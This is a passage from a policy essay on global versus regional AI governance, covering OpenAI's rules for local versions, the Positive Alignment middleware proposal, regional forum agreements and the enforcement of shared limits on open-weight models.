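| Tone, dialect and school curriculum | Hardly | Yes | A lot | The region, or the user |
| Children's use of chatbots | A little | Usually | A lot | The region, with shared measurement |
| Spending limits for AI agents that trade abroad | Yes | Usually | Somewhat | A common minimum, stricter if a region wishes |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Usually | Little | A common minimum |
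| Publishing weights that could help someone start a pandemic | Yes | No | Yes, about openness | All regions, before release |
| AI that could make a government impossible to remove | Not at first | Perhaps not | Rulers and citizens may disagree | Limits that the government can't waive |

The fifth case shows why the questions don't have equal weight. Countries disagree sincerely about open weights, which can give poorer ones some independence from American companies. Such disagreement would normally favour local choice. But if a release could cause a pandemic, the people who opposed it would suffer too, and nobody could reverse it. In such cases, the reach and irreversibility of the harm should outweigh differences in preference.

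The last case shows a weakness in the theorem. A dictatorship's control over its own citizens may have few effects abroad, so the theorem implies that the region should decide. But the regional authority is the source of the danger, so "the region's preferences" can't simply mean the preferences of whoever governs it.

Somebody must also answer the test's questions, and those who want control will give convenient answers. A government that wants to publish a model will say the danger is small, while a central regulator may find that everything crosses borders. The European Union has a procedure for such disputes. National parliaments can object that a proposed law belongs at national level, and if the objections reach a third of the parliaments' allotted votes, the European Commission must usually review the proposal. This happened three times between 2012 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew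 one of the proposals. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, ideally with a presumption against irreversible acts while the dispute continues.

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

A few organisations have tried to separate a common core from local variation. OpenAI published its approach in February 2026, with red lines that apply to every deployment, including those under government partnerships. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used to enable severe harms such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people on a large scale, or to erode their participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

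A second set of promises covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Local versions may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI must tell users in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to label anything it adds, and to keep safety-critical information easy to get.

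An Estonian history lesson could therefore use local examples and follow the national curriculum, but couldn't present a disputed event as settled to please a minister. The rule on omissions offers less protection than it seems to, because if a law forbids several facts on one side of a dispute, the answer will be unbalanced even with a notice.

These rules mostly fit the assignment test. They let language and teaching methods vary, but not the limits on help with weapons. The bans on persecution and mass surveillance also cover cases where a national government is the danger. However, the promises about facts and omissions don't cover everything built on OpenAI's models. If a ministry ran its own chatbot on one of these models, the red lines would apply, but the February statement doesn't promise that the chatbot's users would be told about missing information.

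OpenAI writes the rules, interprets them and checks its own compliance. The statement names no outside body that could inspect a local version or hear a complaint, and it doesn't give a partner government a vote on the red lines. This is closer to decentralisation than to polycentric governance, because OpenAI decides how much authority to share. Estonia still has some independent power, since it can regulate the product or choose another supplier.

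As a simple outside check, a university in each partner country could put the same thousand factual questions to the global and local versions every month and publish the differences. OpenAI would have to provide access to both versions and to any standing instructions that change the answers. It could still disagree with the results, but it would no longer be the only one with access to them.

### A market in values

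*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) divides common from local rules differently, by separating preventing harm from helping people to flourish. It argues that some central control is probably compatible with safety but not with helping people to flourish, because that depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs, and any central definition of a good life would become paternalistic or authoritarian. Its 16 authors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who write in a personal capacity.

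They propose putting a layer of "middleware" between a capable model and its users. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, for instance, and an online community could elect a council to decide how strict its AI agents should be. Members who disliked the result could copy the package, change it and leave. This would also suit dissidents in authoritarian countries and religious minorities in secular ones, as long as their governments let them choose.

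Because these communities needn't follow national borders, the approach avoids one of the main problems with national models. It also doesn't need a separate base model for each community. Laukkonen and colleagues would still like several different base models, so that one company's values don't limit every package built on top.

They suggest that governments could set broad goals and license private regulators to check whether AI systems meet them. Auditors would test whether a package upheld its advertised values. Standing teams, like those that respond to cybersecurity emergencies, would watch for conflicts between agents. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. A government could reduce this problem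 by assigning regulators to companies and withdrawing the licences of careless regulators.

Some companies have asked the public to help write rules for their models, but kept the final decision. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about a thousand Americans to propose principles, which researchers then used to train a model. That model showed less bias than a comparison model on several social measures and performed about as well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec in response, but rejected some requests, including one for customised political content.

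Laukkonen and colleagues say much more about how communities could vary an AI system than about who would set and enforce the shared safety limits. That emphasis is understandable in a paper about flourishing, but the shared limits matter more than local variation for preventing catastrophes.

### What regional forums agree on

Governments might also converge without a global authority. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) summarises a Cambridge study of 327 documents from four international forums: the Asia-Pacific group APEC, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The study found that the forums pursue similar goals with different tools. They disagree more about data. APEC and the G20 favour moving it across borders, while the African Union and ASEAN want more domestic control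 over it.

A larger analysis covers 1,041 documents from nine international bodies. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), its lead researcher describes how four forums approach transparency:

- APEC stresses human officials who approve a system and keep the final say.
- ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.
- The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms.
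- The G20 relies on shared principles that each member applies in its own way.

Turobov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because he thinks all four let people examine, challenge and correct AI decisions. He argues that countries could cooperate more easily if they judged each other's rules by what they achieve. Since the forums reached similar priorities without negotiating a treaty, he also expects their agreement to survive political disputes.

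Judging rules by their results is sensible, but policy documents state what governments want and don't show whether their rules work. It also isn't clear that the four approaches achieve the same thing. If a bank tells a woman that AI rejected her loan application, she knows whom to question but may have no right to an answer. She may never learn that AI was involved if an official approved the system in advance. To show that the approaches are equivalent, researchers would have to follow similar complaints under each one and count how many wrong decisions were corrected.

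Mutual recognition has higher stakes in aviation, where countries follow common international safety standards and often rely on each other's approval of an aircraft. The American regulator missed a dangerous flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls when it approved the plane, and other regulators' heavy reliance on that approval helped to spread the mistake. Those regulators could still act independently, which helped to limit the damage. China grounded the plane the day after its second fatal crash, in March 2019. Europe's regulator did so one day later, and the American regulator one day after that.

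Countries could recognise each other's AI tests in the same way and keep the right to suspend a model. Suspension would work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights have been published.

The forums also agree on the wrong subjects for preventing a permanent loss. Turobov lists their common priorities as accountability, jobs, data protection, security cooperation, and uses of AI in climate and health. Working on these can build trust, and security cooperation could grow into something stronger. But agreeing that AI decisions should be explainable doesn't commit anyone to keep a dangerous model secure.

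### Who enforces the core when weights are open

OpenAI can enforce its red lines on a hosted model by blocking a customer. A developer that publishes weights loses that power. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses and sue a company that breaks it, but the licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who downloads the model anonymously.

Others can enforce part of the core. Websites that distribute models can remove versions advertised for crime, cloud companies can refuse to run them, and governments can prosecute users within their borders. Public buyers can require tests before a hospital or school adopts a regional model. These measures should reduce careless and casual misuse, but none of them stops a capable group that runs a private copy on its own computers.

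The last reliable chance to control the worst dangers therefore comes before the model's weights are published. The developer and independent testers would have to find out what the model could do with its safeguards removed. If it could give substantial help with a pandemic weapon, the developer could keep the weights private and let regions adapt the model through the developer's servers. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might also help, although a determined user could try to train it back in.

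Open weights create a conflict for supporters of local variety. Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments with values to use open-weight models, because developers can change such models freely. That freedom also makes a common core hardest to enforce on them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the weights of models below an agreed level of dangerous capability and to offer the rest only as hosted models with good tools for local adaptation. Regions that used the hosted models would depend on the developer's goodwill, so they would need a say in the limits and some protection against losing access.

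### Whether today's regional models qualify

Regional AI already meets some of the conditions for polycentric governance. Projects exist at several levels, from a single Swiss canton to all of Southeast Asia, and they try different approaches. National safety institutes compare methods through joint tests, which lets them learn from each other.

Countries that build on other developers' models have less autonomy in practice than on paper. Meta could stop publishing new Llama models without consulting any of the countries that use them. Those countries' projects could keep the weights they have, but these would fall further behind. Some countries have real control over how their model behaves but very little over the base model it is built on. Chinese developers have their own base models but must all follow the same political rules, so their technical independence doesn't make them independent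 centres of authority.

Accountability is patchy too. When a national project doesn't disclose its base model, citizens and neighbouring governments can't easily find out whether a known flaw affects it. Shared laws and courts can deal with part of this problem within the European Union, but most other regions have nothing comparable.

The largest gaps are in shared rules and dispute settlement. No binding worldwide agreement defines which models are too dangerous to publish, or requires a country to warn others when its model fails. If Indonesia believed that a Brazilian model was helping criminals attack its hospitals, it could complain through diplomats, block some services or ask Brazil's police for help. But no international AI authority exists that could inspect the model or order its suspension. For dangers that cross borders, today's regional models are therefore closer to fragmentation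 than to polycentric governance.
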